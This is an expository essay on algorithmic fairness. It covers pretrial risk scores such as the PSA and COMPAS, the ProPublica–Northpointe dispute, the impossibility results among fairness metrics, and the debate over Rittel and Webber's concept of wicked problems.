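# Algorithmic Fairness as a Wicked Problem

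## Automated decisions and the measures of fairness

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether algorithms used to make decisions about people treat different groups fairly. These decisions include whether a court releases a defendant before trial, whether a city investigates someone for welfare fraud, and who gets a loan or a job interview. Computer scientists do most of the research, and lawyers, philosophers and social scientists debate it with them. An automated decision is one that an algorithm makes by itself, or that an official makes after seeing an algorithm's output. A disparity is any difference between groups in decisions, errors or outcomes, whatever its cause.

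Researchers have developed many fairness metrics, which are mathematical conditions on a model's decisions or errors across groups, and techniques for making a model meet them. Some scholars doubt that this work can settle much, because they regard fairness as a "wicked problem", planning theorists' term for a social problem with no agreed formulation and no final solution. Judging that claim requires knowing what the metrics measure and why they conflict. This section starts with pretrial release in the United States, where the field's most famous dispute began.

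### How a risk score is built

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Many American courts give the judge a risk score, which is a model's estimate of the likelihood of an outcome such as a new arrest. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed one widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. The PSA's formula is public, so anyone can trace how it turns raw data into the score used in court.

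According to a Stanford Law School factsheet (2019), the developers collected 1.5 million pretrial cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions, dating from October 2001 to December 2011. They built the tool on about 750,000 of these cases, all involving people whom a court had released at some point before trial. They used only these cases because nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done outside, but this excluded the people whom judges thought too risky to release at all.

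Each case also needs a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The PSA has three: missing a court hearing, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offense. Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, because a burglar who is never caught is recorded as a success and an innocent person who is arrested is recorded as a failure. If police patrol one neighborhood more heavily than another, its residents will be arrested more often for the same conduct.

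To build the model, the PSA's developers used logistic regression, a standard method that estimates how much each fact about a person raises or lowers the odds of the outcome. They tried hundreds of facts, including employment, housing and drug use, and kept the nine that predicted best, all concerning age, the current case or the criminal record. They rounded the results to points that a clerk could add up by hand.

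Suppose the police arrest a 22-year-old for theft. He already has another charge pending, one misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date last year, and he has never served a sentence. The point tables for new arrests in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) give him 2 points for his age, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date. Seven points convert to a 5 on a scale of 1 to 6. In the data behind the tool, 48% of people with a 5 were arrested again before trial. If he were 23, he would get no points for age and would score a 4, where the rate was 30%.

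A score of 5 does not by itself determine what the judge should do. Somebody has to set a threshold above which officials treat a person differently. The PSA has one built in, a "violence flag" for anyone with four or more points on its violence scale (the young man in the example has two). Each jurisdiction sets the other thresholds itself, in a grid that matches the scores for missed hearings and new arrests to a presumed level of release. The lowest level carries no extra conditions, and higher ones can include regular check-ins, a curfew or electronic monitoring. The same organization's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains that a committee of local judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers and others fills in the grid, and that the first time they do so, they do not know how often people in their county with a given score miss hearings or are arrested again.

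The judge looks up the box in the grid, hears both sides, and can consider the charge, the victim's views or the defendant's job and housing. The grid covers only people whom the judge has decided to release, since state and federal law govern who is eligible for detention. The judge also has discretion to depart from the grid altogether, so the decision may not follow the score.

### The COMPAS dispute

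Several numbers describe how well a flag works, and the argument over fairness depends on distinguishing them. The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, here a new arrest. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the outcome who are flagged. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with the outcome who are flagged. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome. Predictive parity means that the PPV is the same in every group, so a flag is right equally often for each.

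The false positive rate and the positive predictive value both depend on the number of people wrongly flagged, but they have different denominators. This difference explains most of what follows.

In May 2016, the news organization ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe. COMPAS turns the answers to 137 questions, none of them about race, into scores from 1 to 10. Northpointe kept the exact calculation secret, so the journalists tested the output. Through a public records request, they got the scores of everyone Broward County, Florida, had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the pretrial cases, looked up who had a new arrest within two years, and counted any score above "low", meaning 5 or more, as a flag. The rates in this table are calculated from the full counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed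 the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 1,901 | 966 |
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The journalists emphasized the false positive rates. Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been flagged as higher risk. False negatives favored white defendants. Among defendants who were arrested again, COMPAS had rated 48% of the white ones and 28% of the black ones as low risk.

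Northpointe rejected the charge of bias. In its *Response to ProPublica*, it argued that the journalists had chosen statistics that ignored the different base rates, and that its scales were equally accurate for both groups. Its main evidence was predictive parity, the last row of the table, where the gap is 63% against 59% and, if anything, in the opposite direction from the alleged bias. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that it had taken the base rates into account. One of its tests did adjust for later arrests, as well as for age, sex and criminal record, and still found black defendants 45% more likely to get a higher score.

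Three criminologists with no stake in the product then sided with Northpointe on the statistics. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp reanalyzed ProPublica's data and compared arrest rates within each risk category. Among defendants whom COMPAS had rated low risk, 29% of those who were white and 35% of those who were black were arrested again. The figures were 53% and 56% in the medium category, and 73% and 75% in the high category. This property, where a given score corresponds to the same rate of the outcome in every group, is called calibration, and the testing profession has long used it as its standard for bias.

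Their other complaints hold up less well. They objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones, but ProPublica had also repeated its analysis counting only high scores as flags. Among defendants who were not rearrested, black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to be flagged. They also objected that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, not for people awaiting trial. That is a serious criticism of Broward County's practice, but it doesn't favor either analysis, since both used the same pretrial defendants.

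Each side was right by its own metric. They roughly agreed on the counts but disagreed about which total to divide by. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, calls the two positions "separation" and "sufficiency". ProPublica wanted separation, under which people with the same outcome have the same chance of being flagged, regardless of group. Northpointe wanted sufficiency, under which people with the same flag have the same chance of the outcome, regardless of group. Both seem like properties a fair tool should have, so the obvious next idea was to build a tool with both.

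### Why no tool could have satisfied both sides

It can't be done with defendants like Broward County's, and the reason is arithmetic. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out the formula that connects the rates. With *p* for the base rate, it runs:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

In a group of *N* people, *pN* have the outcome, and the tool correctly flags TPR × *pN* of them. If 70% of all flags are correct, there are 30 wrong flags for every 70 correct ones. The formula's middle fraction is this ratio, so multiplying the number of correct flags by it gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that number by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not have the outcome gives the false positive rate.

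Suppose the tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people each, with a base rate of 50% in group A and 20% in group B. It works equally well for both by Northpointe's measure, since 70% of its flags are correct in each group. It also catches 70% of the true cases in each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| True cases caught (70%) | 350 | 140 |
| All flags (70% of them right) | 500 | 200 |
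| Wrong flags | 150 | 60 |
| People who are not true cases | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

The formula gives the same answers, 1 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.3 for group A and 1/4 × 3/7 × 0.7 = 0.075 for group B. An innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be flagged, although no one has treated the two groups differently in the calculation. Group A has more true cases, so it gets more flags and therefore more wrong flags, which are spread over fewer innocent people.

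Three changes could equalize the false positive rates, but each would make another measure unequal. The first is to lower group A's rate to 7.5% while keeping flags right 70% of the time. Under the formula, the tool could then catch only 17.5% of group A's true cases, against 70% in group B. The second is to lower group A's rate to 7.5% while still catching 70% of its true cases. A flag in group A would then have to be right about 90% of the time, which would require a much better model for that group and still break predictive parity. The third is to raise group B's rate to 30% by wrongly flagging another 180 of its members, but a flag there would then be right only 37% of the time.

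The COMPAS false positive rates for black and white defendants differ by about 21 percentage points, and most of that gap would have appeared in any equally accurate tool that kept predictive parity. Putting the white base rate into the formula with the black defendants' other two figures gives a false positive rate of about 27%, which removes about 17 of the 21 points. Using the black base rate with the white defendants' figures accounts for about 15. The gap can still be harmful. The base rate here is a rate of arrests, and Flores and colleagues themselves write that the difference reflects "the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system". The formula cannot separate a difference in conduct from a difference in policing.

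Chouldechova showed that if base rates differ between two groups and a tool's flags are right equally often in both, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate (the share of true cases that the tool misses). An exception is a tool whose flags are never wrong, because its false positive rate is zero in both groups.

A second proof covers scores as well as yes-or-no flags. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that three fairness conditions can hold together only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups, and that people who do not have it also get the same average score in both groups.

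Let *x* be the average score of people who have the outcome and *y* the average score of people who do not, and suppose both averages are the same in two groups. Calibration makes each group's overall average score equal to its base rate *p*, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, or (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*(1 − *x*). If the groups have different base rates, this equation can hold for both only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. Prediction must then be perfect, with a score of 1 for everyone who has the outcome and 0 for everyone else.

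Settling for approximate fairness does not help much, because Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the three conditions can hold approximately only when the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. COMPAS is far from either. Its base rates are 51% and 39%, and when ProPublica compared pairs of defendants, the tool's risk categories put them in the right order only about 64% of the time. Abandoning the computer does not help either, because the proofs apply to any method of assigning risk, including a judge's hunch. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a later review by one of the three researchers, attributes the problem to "the very act of predicting risk".

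The theorems do not rule out every combination, however. Calibration of a score is a different condition from predictive parity of a flag, since a calibrated score can produce flags that are right more often in one group than in another. The same review describes later work that uses this difference. In that work, the algorithm issues calibrated scores and an official applies a cut-off to them. The resulting decisions have equal error rates, but only if the official follows the cut-off mechanically.

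### Bias corrections and bias audits

A bias correction is a change to the data, the model or the threshold that is meant to satisfy a fairness metric. The developer has to pick the metric first.

Changing the data means altering the past cases before the model learns from them. The developer may give some cases more weight than others, as Amsterdam did with a welfare model, or may change the recorded facts about people. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) describes one such "repair", which replaces each person's raw value with their rank within their own group. A black defendant who is riskier than 90% of black defendants then gets the same value as a white defendant who is riskier than 90% of white defendants. With one cut-off for everybody, the court would detain the same share of each group. This satisfies statistical parity,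 a metric that does not depend on who later has the outcome being predicted.

During training, the developer changes the objective of the fitting procedure and leaves the data unchanged. Ordinary fitting minimizes prediction error. The developer can add a penalty that grows with, say, the gap between two groups' false positive rates, so that the fitted model has a smaller gap but somewhat more error. The increase in error depends on the size of the penalty, which somebody has to choose.

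The threshold is the easiest thing to change because the model stays as it is. A court might detain white defendants who score above 4 but black defendants only if they score above 6. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that separate thresholds like these are the best way to meet either statistical parity or equal false positive rates, if "best" means preventing the most violent crime for a given cost of detention. They also proved that without a fairness condition the best rule is a single threshold, which they note is also a kind of equality because it holds everyone to the same standard regardless of race.

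Chouldechova tried a correction of this sort on the Broward County scores. According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, she interpreted the scores differently so that they were wrong equally often about black and white defendants. The share of predictions that were correct stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants, so the gap that Northpointe cared about widened from 4 points to 10. County officials said they had not changed how they used COMPAS.

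A bias audit compares a system's results across groups. In a typical audit, such as ProPublica's investigation, the auditor obtains the scores, finds out what happened to the people afterwards, decides what counts as a flag and what counts as the outcome, and computes the rates for each group. An auditor does not need to see inside the model, which is why journalists could audit a secret formula. But the choice of metric can determine the audit's conclusion, as it did when Flores and colleagues ran their own audit on ProPublica's data. The PSA's developers checked whether people in the same risk category failed at similar rates regardless of race or gender, and reported that they did. This kind of calibration test, which COMPAS passed, does not by itself show how the false positive rates compare.

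Audits of this kind have become fairly routine for pretrial tools. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) tested the PSA by race and by gender on 4,570 cases in South Dakota, and Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research lists a study of more than 20,000 people in Fulton County, Georgia. The auditor also chooses which groups to compare. The COMPAS dispute was almost entirely about black and white defendants, and a separate study, *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), focused on Hispanic defendants. Auditors face the same gap in the records as developers do, because when a court keeps someone in jail until trial, nobody finds out whether the flag was right.

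## The wicked problem in planning theory and its critics

Horst Rittel, a German design theorist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the term "wicked problem" in a seminar there in 1967, almost fifty years before the dispute over COMPAS. Six years later, he and Melvin Webber, a colleague in city planning, made the full case for the idea in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973), an article about freeways, poverty and street crime. By 2021, Google Scholar listed more than 17,000 works that cited the article, some of which argue that the idea was a mistake.

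### Planning by experts

Rittel and Webber attacked rational-comprehensive planning, the model in which experts fix the goals, compare all the options and choose the best. The political scientist Banfield gives a standard statement of the model in *Ends and Means in Planning* (1959). The planner lists the possible courses of action, works out the consequences of each, and picks the one whose consequences he prefers. Banfield acknowledged that real planners can consider alternatives only as fully as their time and money permit.

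In the 1960s planners added tools from the military and the space program to the model. Operations research uses mathematics to work out how best to run an operation, for example how much stock a warehouse should hold. Systems analysis extended the approach to larger choices, such as which weapons to buy. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson told federal civilian agencies to budget the way the Defense Department did, by stating their objectives and comparing the costs and benefits of different ways to reach them. Rittel and Webber wrote that many planners now pictured an ideal system of government that would search continuously for goals, simulate its options, monitor the results and correct its errors.

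Meanwhile, American cities had been tearing down neighborhoods on expert advice under a policy called urban renewal. After the Housing Act of 1949, the federal government covered most of the loss when a city bought a "blighted" district, cleared it and sold the land to developers. Boston did this at the end of the 1950s to the West End, a working-class and largely Italian-American neighborhood. About 2,700 families lost their homes, and developers built luxury apartment towers on the site. The project solved the problem if the problem was substandard housing in the West End, but many residents had never considered the neighborhood a slum and saw the demolition itself as the problem.

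Rittel and Webber opened their article with the protests that programs like this had provoked, against redevelopment, highway routes, police methods and welfare offices. Earlier engineers and officials had paved the streets, piped in clean water and built sewers, and hardly anyone disputed what counted as success in those tasks. Rittel and Webber thought the remaining problems were the ones where people did dispute it, not that the professionals had become worse at their jobs. The professions had learned to judge programs by their efficiency, but the public had begun to ask who gained from them and who lost.

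Charles Lindblom, an economist at Yale, had criticized the same model on different grounds in 1959, in *The Science of "Muddling Through"*. He argued that administrators do not and cannot settle their values first. The University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?* sets out his comparison of two methods. In the "root", or rational-comprehensive, method, an official clarifies the objectives, looks for the best means of achieving them and considers every important factor. In the "branch" method, or muddling through, the official compares a few policies, usually ones close to what the agency already does, and chooses values and policy together.

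In one of Lindblom's examples, which could have come from the West End, an official has to move tenants out of condemned tenements. He wants to empty the buildings quickly, find the tenants decent housing and avoid friction with residents of other neighborhoods who don't want them there. He can't say in the abstract how many weeks of delay a better apartment is worth. He finds out by choosing between two actual plans, one of which takes longer but houses people better.

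Lindblom also replaced the test of a good policy. Under the root method, a policy is good if it can be shown to be the best means to an agreed end, while under the branch method it is usually enough that people agree on the policy itself. He noted that liberals could support wider old-age insurance to strengthen federal welfare programs, and conservatives could support it to weaken union demands for private pensions. He conceded that the branch method neglects important outcomes, options and values. He defended it partly by arguing that officials who move in small steps can correct their mistakes, a claim Rittel and Webber later disputed.

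### Churchman's editorial

Rittel's term first appeared in print in *Wicked Problems* (Churchman, 1967), a two-page editorial in *Management Science* by C. West Churchman, a leading figure in operations research who organized the Berkeley seminar. Churchman defined wicked problems as social problems that are ill-formulated and involve confusing information, many decision makers with conflicting values, and consequences that are hard to trace. The same issue included papers on scheduling a woolen mill and on mathematical models for controlling water pollution.

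Churchman criticized how members of his own profession handled such problems. They took one part, found a feasible solution to it and left the rest to a manager. He compared this to taming an animal's growl, which removes the warning but leaves the animal just as dangerous. He concluded that anyone who tames only part of a wicked problem does something morally wrong.

Churchman thought that telling the manager what the model leaves out was a weak defense. He argued that after months of expensive data collection and a large computer program, the manager will believe that most of the problem has been dealt with, whatever the analyst says. He left open whether informing the manager means protecting oneself legally or trying to reach a shared understanding of what remains unsolved. Taken literally, his principle would forbid almost all applied research, since nobody tames the whole of a problem,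 and he admitted that many of his colleagues would find it ridiculous. His claim about the effect on managers is more modest and could be tested, but he gave no evidence for it.

### The ten properties

Rittel and Webber used "wicked" to mean something like malignant or tricky, and wrote that they were not calling the problems themselves immoral. They did think it objectionable for a planner to treat a wicked problem as a tame one. Their examples of tame problems are solving an equation, finding the structure of an unknown chemical compound and achieving checkmate in five moves. Each has a clear goal, and it is clear whether someone has reached it. They thought nearly all public policy issues, including freeway routes, tax rates and school curricula, lack both features. They listed ten properties that distinguish wicked problems from tame ones.

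A wicked problem has no definitive formulation, and most of its other properties depend on this one. Someone who sets a chess puzzle can write down everything the solver needs to know, but nobody can do that for poverty. If poverty means low income, its source may be a weak regional economy or a workforce without the right skills. If the problem is skills, then its statement has to include what is wrong with the schools. The problem may instead be poor health, in which case the statement has to cover the clinics. An analyst who has settled on one of these diagnoses has also decided, in outline, what to do about it. Systems engineering textbooks told analysts to understand the problem, then gather information, then work out a solution, but Rittel and Webber argued that nobody knows which information to gather without some solution in mind.

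Street crime, similarly, has many possible explanations, including too few police, too many police, too many guns, bad laws and too little opportunity, and the choice of explanation determines the remedy. Rittel and Webber doubted that evidence would settle the choice, because people can always explain away a result that goes against them. They thought the analyst's own view of the world usually decided it. There is also no complete list of remedies, as there is of legal moves in chess, so somebody has to judge which ideas to consider. A city could disarm its police, repeal the laws against marijuana and so reduce crime by definition, or, in Rittel and Webber's example, give free loot to would-be thieves.

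This led Rittel and Webber to call setting up a mathematical optimization model "the wicked part of the problem". Setting up the model means defining the options, the constraints and a measure of performance, and they thought this probably mattered more than the search for the best option that follows. Suppose a city can afford one fire station to serve 9,000 people downtown and 1,000 on the outskirts. From site A, a fire engine reaches downtown in 3 minutes and the outskirts in 12. From site B, it reaches both in 6. A model would select site A if it minimized the average wait, which is 3.9 minutes with A and 6 with B, but site B if it minimized the longest wait. Both calculations are easy, but neither shows which measure the city should use.

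Without an agreed measure, it is also unclear when the work is finished. Planners have no equivalent of a solved equation, so they stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Solutions to wicked problems are good or bad rather than true or false. Many people are entitled to judge them, but none has the authority to settle the question. Nobody can run a final test either, because the consequences of a policy keep spreading for years, and a late one may outweigh all the early benefits.

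Rittel and Webber's statement that "there is no objective definition of equity" belongs with these properties. A freeway that shortens one family's commute may destroy another family's street, so a solution for one group creates a problem for another. Rittel and Webber argued that without an overriding social theory or ethic, nobody can say which group is right, and that leaving the choice to experts does not help because they have no value-free answer either. This doesn't quite prove that equity has no objective definition, since people can disagree about equity, as they can about facts, while some of them are right. It does show that an official cannot prove the right answer to people who reject it in the way a mathematician can prove a theorem, so the distinction makes little practical difference to someone who has to govern people on every side.

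Two more properties limit what planners can learn from experience. First, every attempt counts. Planners can't easily undo a freeway they built to see how it works, and pupils carry the effects of an experimental curriculum into adult life. Second, every wicked problem is essentially unique, because some detail that distinguishes it from earlier cases may matter more than all the similarities. A city planning a subway may resemble San Francisco, but if its residents live and commute differently, San Francisco's solution could fail there.

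Every wicked problem is also a symptom of another one. Street crime may be a symptom of poverty, and poverty a symptom of something larger. No logical rule determines the level at which a planner should intervene. A problem defined at a high level becomes too general to act on, while intervening at a low level treats only symptoms. Rittel and Webber used this point against policies of small steps like Lindblom's. They argued that a small improvement at the wrong level, such as computerizing an administrative process, can make the larger problem harder to address.

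The last property concerns blame. Scientists don't blame a colleague for publishing a hypothesis that turns out to be false, if the colleague followed the rules. Planners have "no right to be wrong", because other people live with the results. This property describes the planner's responsibilities and would also hold for many tame problems, such as calculating the load on a bridge.

### The case against the concept

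The bridge illustrates a general complaint, that the list mixes different kinds of things and nobody knows what a problem needs to qualify as wicked. Rittel and Webber wrote that there were at least ten distinguishing properties but never said how many of them a problem must have. In *Wicked Problems*, the philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos (2021) pointed out that all social problems are wicked on a broad reading, but almost none are on a strict one. Writers since Rittel and Webber have not resolved this. In *Studying Wicked Problems Forty Years On*, Danken, Dribbisch and Lange (2016) reviewed more than a hundred articles and complained of the lack of a clear underlying definition.

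Peters and Tarpey (2019), in *Are wicked problems really so wicked?*, tested the strict reading by surveying policy experts, who thought that few, if any, policy problems had all the attributes. According to *What's so wicked about wicked problems?* (2019), a summary by the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG), Peters had also argued that ordinary policy problems have some of the attributes. The survey measures perceptions, and its results refute only the view that a wicked problem must have all ten properties. The results are still awkward for Rittel and Webber, who applied the label to nearly every issue in public policy. Peters and Tarpey would keep the attributes and use them individually to understand particular problems.

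Another objection is that Rittel and Webber misunderstood science. In their abstract they wrote that the search for a scientific basis for social policy "is bound to fail". Arrhenius and Roussos, in *The wicked, wicked problems* (2026), reply that Rittel and Webber mistook a simplified picture of 1960s engineering for science in general. Natural scientists also face problems that are hard to define and hard to test, such as how much the planet will eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubles. Social scientists have learned a lot about what policies do. Arrhenius and Roussos cite Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee, who won the 2019 Nobel prize in economics for field experiments on reducing poverty.

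The critics are clearly right about experiments, and they would have been right in 1973. Poverty was Rittel and Webber's leading example of a wicked problem, yet a reversible trial of a remedy for it had begun in 1968. The federal government started paying a guaranteed minimum income to randomly chosen poor families in New Jersey so that researchers could compare how much they worked with similar families outside the program. Rittel and Webber's claim that every attempt counts fits freeways much better than cash payments. However, someone still had to decide to measure hours of work, and when the families turned out to work slightly less, researchers could not tell from the data whether the higher income justified the reduction. Rittel and Webber were too pessimistic about finding out what a policy does, but their point about choosing the measure is still valid.

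The most thorough rejection comes from two scholars of public policy, Turnbull and Hoppe (2018), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*. Part of their complaint is that the policy sciences already had better accounts of public problems. Hoppe and Turnbull name some of these accounts in a later conference paper, *The politicality of problem structuring*. In 1963, Lindblom and the philosopher David Braybrooke described public problems as clusters of interlocking problems belonging to different people. Herbert Simon held that most problems begin as "ill-structured" and become well-structured through long work by professionals who break them into parts. Russell Ackoff wrote of "messes", systems of problems that nobody can solve one by one. The complaint is fair in Lindblom's case, but the works by Simon and Ackoff that Hoppe and Turnbull cite date from 1973 and 1974, and Rittel was already using his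 term in 1967.

Hoppe and Turnbull's philosophical objection is more serious. They argue that a problem is a judgment people make about a gap between how things are and how they ought to be. Because problems have no fixed properties of their own, there can be no natural class of wicked problems. Problems differ in how far people are from agreeing on the facts and the values. Hoppe and Turnbull distinguish four situations: people may agree on both, on neither, on the values while the facts are uncertain, or on the facts while the values conflict. The same issue can move among these over the years, as knowledge improves or a new group gains enough power to reopen a question that seemed settled.

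Turnbull and Hoppe therefore replace wickedness with "problematicity", which they describe mainly as a political distance between the people asking about a problem. It stays high only while the parties maintain that distance. Practitioners reduce it by breaking the problem into smaller questions, closing some and opening others, and negotiating partial answers that let people act. Power, which Rittel and Webber largely neglected, is central to this account. A dominant group can make a problem look well-structured by refusing to hear people who see it differently, as Boston's planners did in the West End.

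Rittel and Webber could accept much of Turnbull and Hoppe's criticism. They too thought that people define a problem by choosing an explanation, and that the choice depends on how they see the world. But they called planning problems "inherently wicked", which suggests that the problems are wicked however people see them. Turnbull and Hoppe have found a real inconsistency in the article, and dropping the word "inherently" would remove most of it.

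In *troubling wicked problems*, the political theorist Carol Bacchi (2018) makes a related objection that is harder to accommodate. Bacchi studies how policies create the problems they claim to address. She argues that when a government calls obesity or climate change a wicked problem, it admits that the causes are many and the solutions uncertain, but takes for granted that "obesity" or "climate change" is the right name for what is wrong. The term thus reinforces the usual view of policy as a reaction to problems that already exist. She cites the political scientist Marlon Barbehön, who makes the same point about urgency, which writers on wicked problems tend to treat as a natural feature of the issue.

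Rittel and Webber's treatment of street crime supports her argument. They listed explanations ranging from too few police to too many, and remedies ranging from disarming officers to giving away loot to would-be thieves. They did not ask why the problem was street crime, when employers who cheat their workers and landlords who ignore the fire code also break the law. "Crime in the streets" was a slogan of Barry Goldwater's 1964 presidential campaign, and Rittel and Webber adopted the phrase along with the subject. They should have been suspicious of it, since the first property they attributed to wicked problems was that such problems have no definitive formulation.

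### Wickedness as a matter of degree

Other critics want to keep the concept but drop the division into wicked and tame. In *Wicked and less wicked problems*, Alford and Head (2017) argue that the division has bad practical effects. Officials who believe a problem cannot be defined or solved do not know where to start. They may also conclude that only a complete transformation will do, and count anything less as failure. Alford and Head think that solving such problems is an impossible and perhaps unnecessary standard, and that governments should aim to make progress and manage them better.

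Their alternative is a nine-cell grid, which ANZSOG's *Wicked and less wicked problems* (2021) describes in detail. One axis records whether officials know both the problem and the solution, only the problem, or neither. The other records whether the people involved share their knowledge and interests, hold different pieces of knowledge but want much the same thing, or differ in both. Tame problems are in one corner and wicked ones in the opposite corner, with most real problems somewhere between. A problem moves toward the wicked corner if, for example, powerful parties can overwhelm weaker ones, or if people have framed the issue in a way that gives some relevant knowledge too little attention.

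Newman and Head (2017), in *Wicked tendencies in policy problems*, examined three cases in which scientific knowledge is central and concluded that technical problems, like social ones, can show wicked tendencies. More information was not enough to resolve these problems.

Researchers are still revising the grid. ANZSOG's *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026) summarizes a recent version by Claudio Lazo, Andrea Kerstens and Angela Greco, who separate the complexity of a system from the divergence among its stakeholders. Their examples come from the Covid-19 pandemic.

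| | Little disagreement | Much disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Manageable system | Delivering food to vulnerable people during lockdown | Rules on remote work |
| Complex system | Allocating hospital resources to Covid-19 patients | Limiting the pandemic's effects on mental health |

A grid like this is more useful than a single label because an official can use it to decide whether to look for better analysis or for a way to handle conflict. But someone has to put each problem in the right cell. The table treats allocating hospital resources as a modeling problem with little disagreement. Yet in 2020 disability-rights groups filed a federal complaint about Alabama's plan for rationing ventilators, which described people with severe intellectual disabilities as unlikely candidates for ventilator support, and the state withdrew the plan. The problem looks analytical only after someone has decided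 whose survival counts and for how much, and Rittel and Webber called that step wicked.

*Interpreting the Distinction between Wicked and Tame Problems* defends a revised form of the original division. It treats wicked and tame as two types of difficulty, which lie in how people perceive a problem and respond to it. On this view, a single project can involve both types, so it makes little sense to ask how wicked the project is overall. This distinction fits the fire station example better than a scale of wickedness does. Finding the site with the lowest average wait is entirely tame, but choosing the average as the measure is wicked, and rating the whole project "moderately wicked" would describe neither task.

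### What survives

Brian Head, Alford's co-author, gives the most sympathetic revision in *Forty years of wicked problems literature* (2019). He accepts that Rittel and Webber did not clearly explain how to plan better. They sketched a process of argument among the people affected, without saying much about who should take part or how it should end. Head would fill this gap with later research on how governments frame problems, design policies and learn from pilot programs. He keeps their central insight that more data cannot settle a conflict of values. He also warns against dividing a messy problem into small technical ones and assuming that solving those will solve the whole.

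Rittel and Webber concluded that planners had no theories for locating the good of a society, dispelling wickedness, or resolving the disputes over equity that come with a plural society. In *The Wickedness of Rittel and Webber's Dilemmas*, Pesch and Vermaas (2020) doubt that better methods can fill this gap. They argue that later writers took up the idea of wickedness but ignored the dilemmas in the title of Rittel and Webber's article. A government that runs more pilot programs and consults more widely can still lack all three theories, and it will still have to favor some people's idea of a good outcome over others'.

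The critics have nonetheless limited what anyone can infer from calling a problem wicked. A wicked problem may still allow useful experiments, worthwhile small improvements and reversible attempts, depending on the case. Some proposed solutions may also be better than others, and Rittel and Webber themselves held that people can judge which are better. To say anything definite about a problem, a writer has to name the properties it has and show that it has them.

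The argument about optimization is that someone must choose the options, the constraints and the measure before a calculation can begin, and that the calculation cannot justify those choices. This argument holds up best against the criticism, partly because it does not depend on the ten properties, a special class of problems or a low opinion of social science. Lindblom's official with the condemned tenements faced the same difficulty in justifying such choices, and so would anyone who had to pick a fairness metric.

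## The view that algorithmic bias can be measured and corrected

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who helped prove that the main fairness metrics conflict, are also among the best-known defenders of using algorithms to reduce discrimination. They argue that judges, recruiters and doctors already make choices between these metrics without stating them, and that an algorithm lets other people inspect, test and change those choices. They do not claim that a calculation can justify the choice of metric.

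Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) called people who held this view "bias-fixers" and counted most large technology companies among them. Their opponents, the "bias-blockers", thought AI should not be used at all for some high-stakes decisions. The bias-fixers' view was dominant at the time, and they had a good argument for it.

### Testing a program and testing a person

Mullainathan (2019), in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, compared two studies he had helped to run. In the first, he and the economist Marianne Bertrand answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés and gave a random half of them distinctively black names. Résumés with white names got 50% more callbacks. Measuring this gap took months of work. The researchers collected help-wanted ads every day, faxed an application for each job, set up voicemail accounts and waited for employers to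 call. They found that employers discriminated on average but could not identify which ones did.

The second study examined a program that ranks patients for extra medical care, and the researchers did not have to disguise what they were doing. Mullainathan likened it to asking the program "what would you do with this patient?" hundreds of thousands of times. Both the researchers and the manufacturer soon had a prototype of a corrected program. By contrast, the usual remedy for biased people is implicit bias training, which Mullainathan thought had a modest effect at best.

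A year earlier, Mullainathan, Kleinberg, the economist Jens Ludwig and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had worked out what this means for courts, in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). American law forbids employers to reject people because of their race or sex, but an employer can usually offer some other reason, and a court has trouble finding out whether it is the real one. An employer who builds an algorithm has to specify what it should predict, which facts it may use and which past cases it should learn from. If the employer keeps those records, an expert can rerun the process with one choice changed and see how much of the disparity disappears. Although the finished model may be too complicated for anyone to explain, the expert can still change one fact in an applicant's file, such as years of experience, and see how the score changes.

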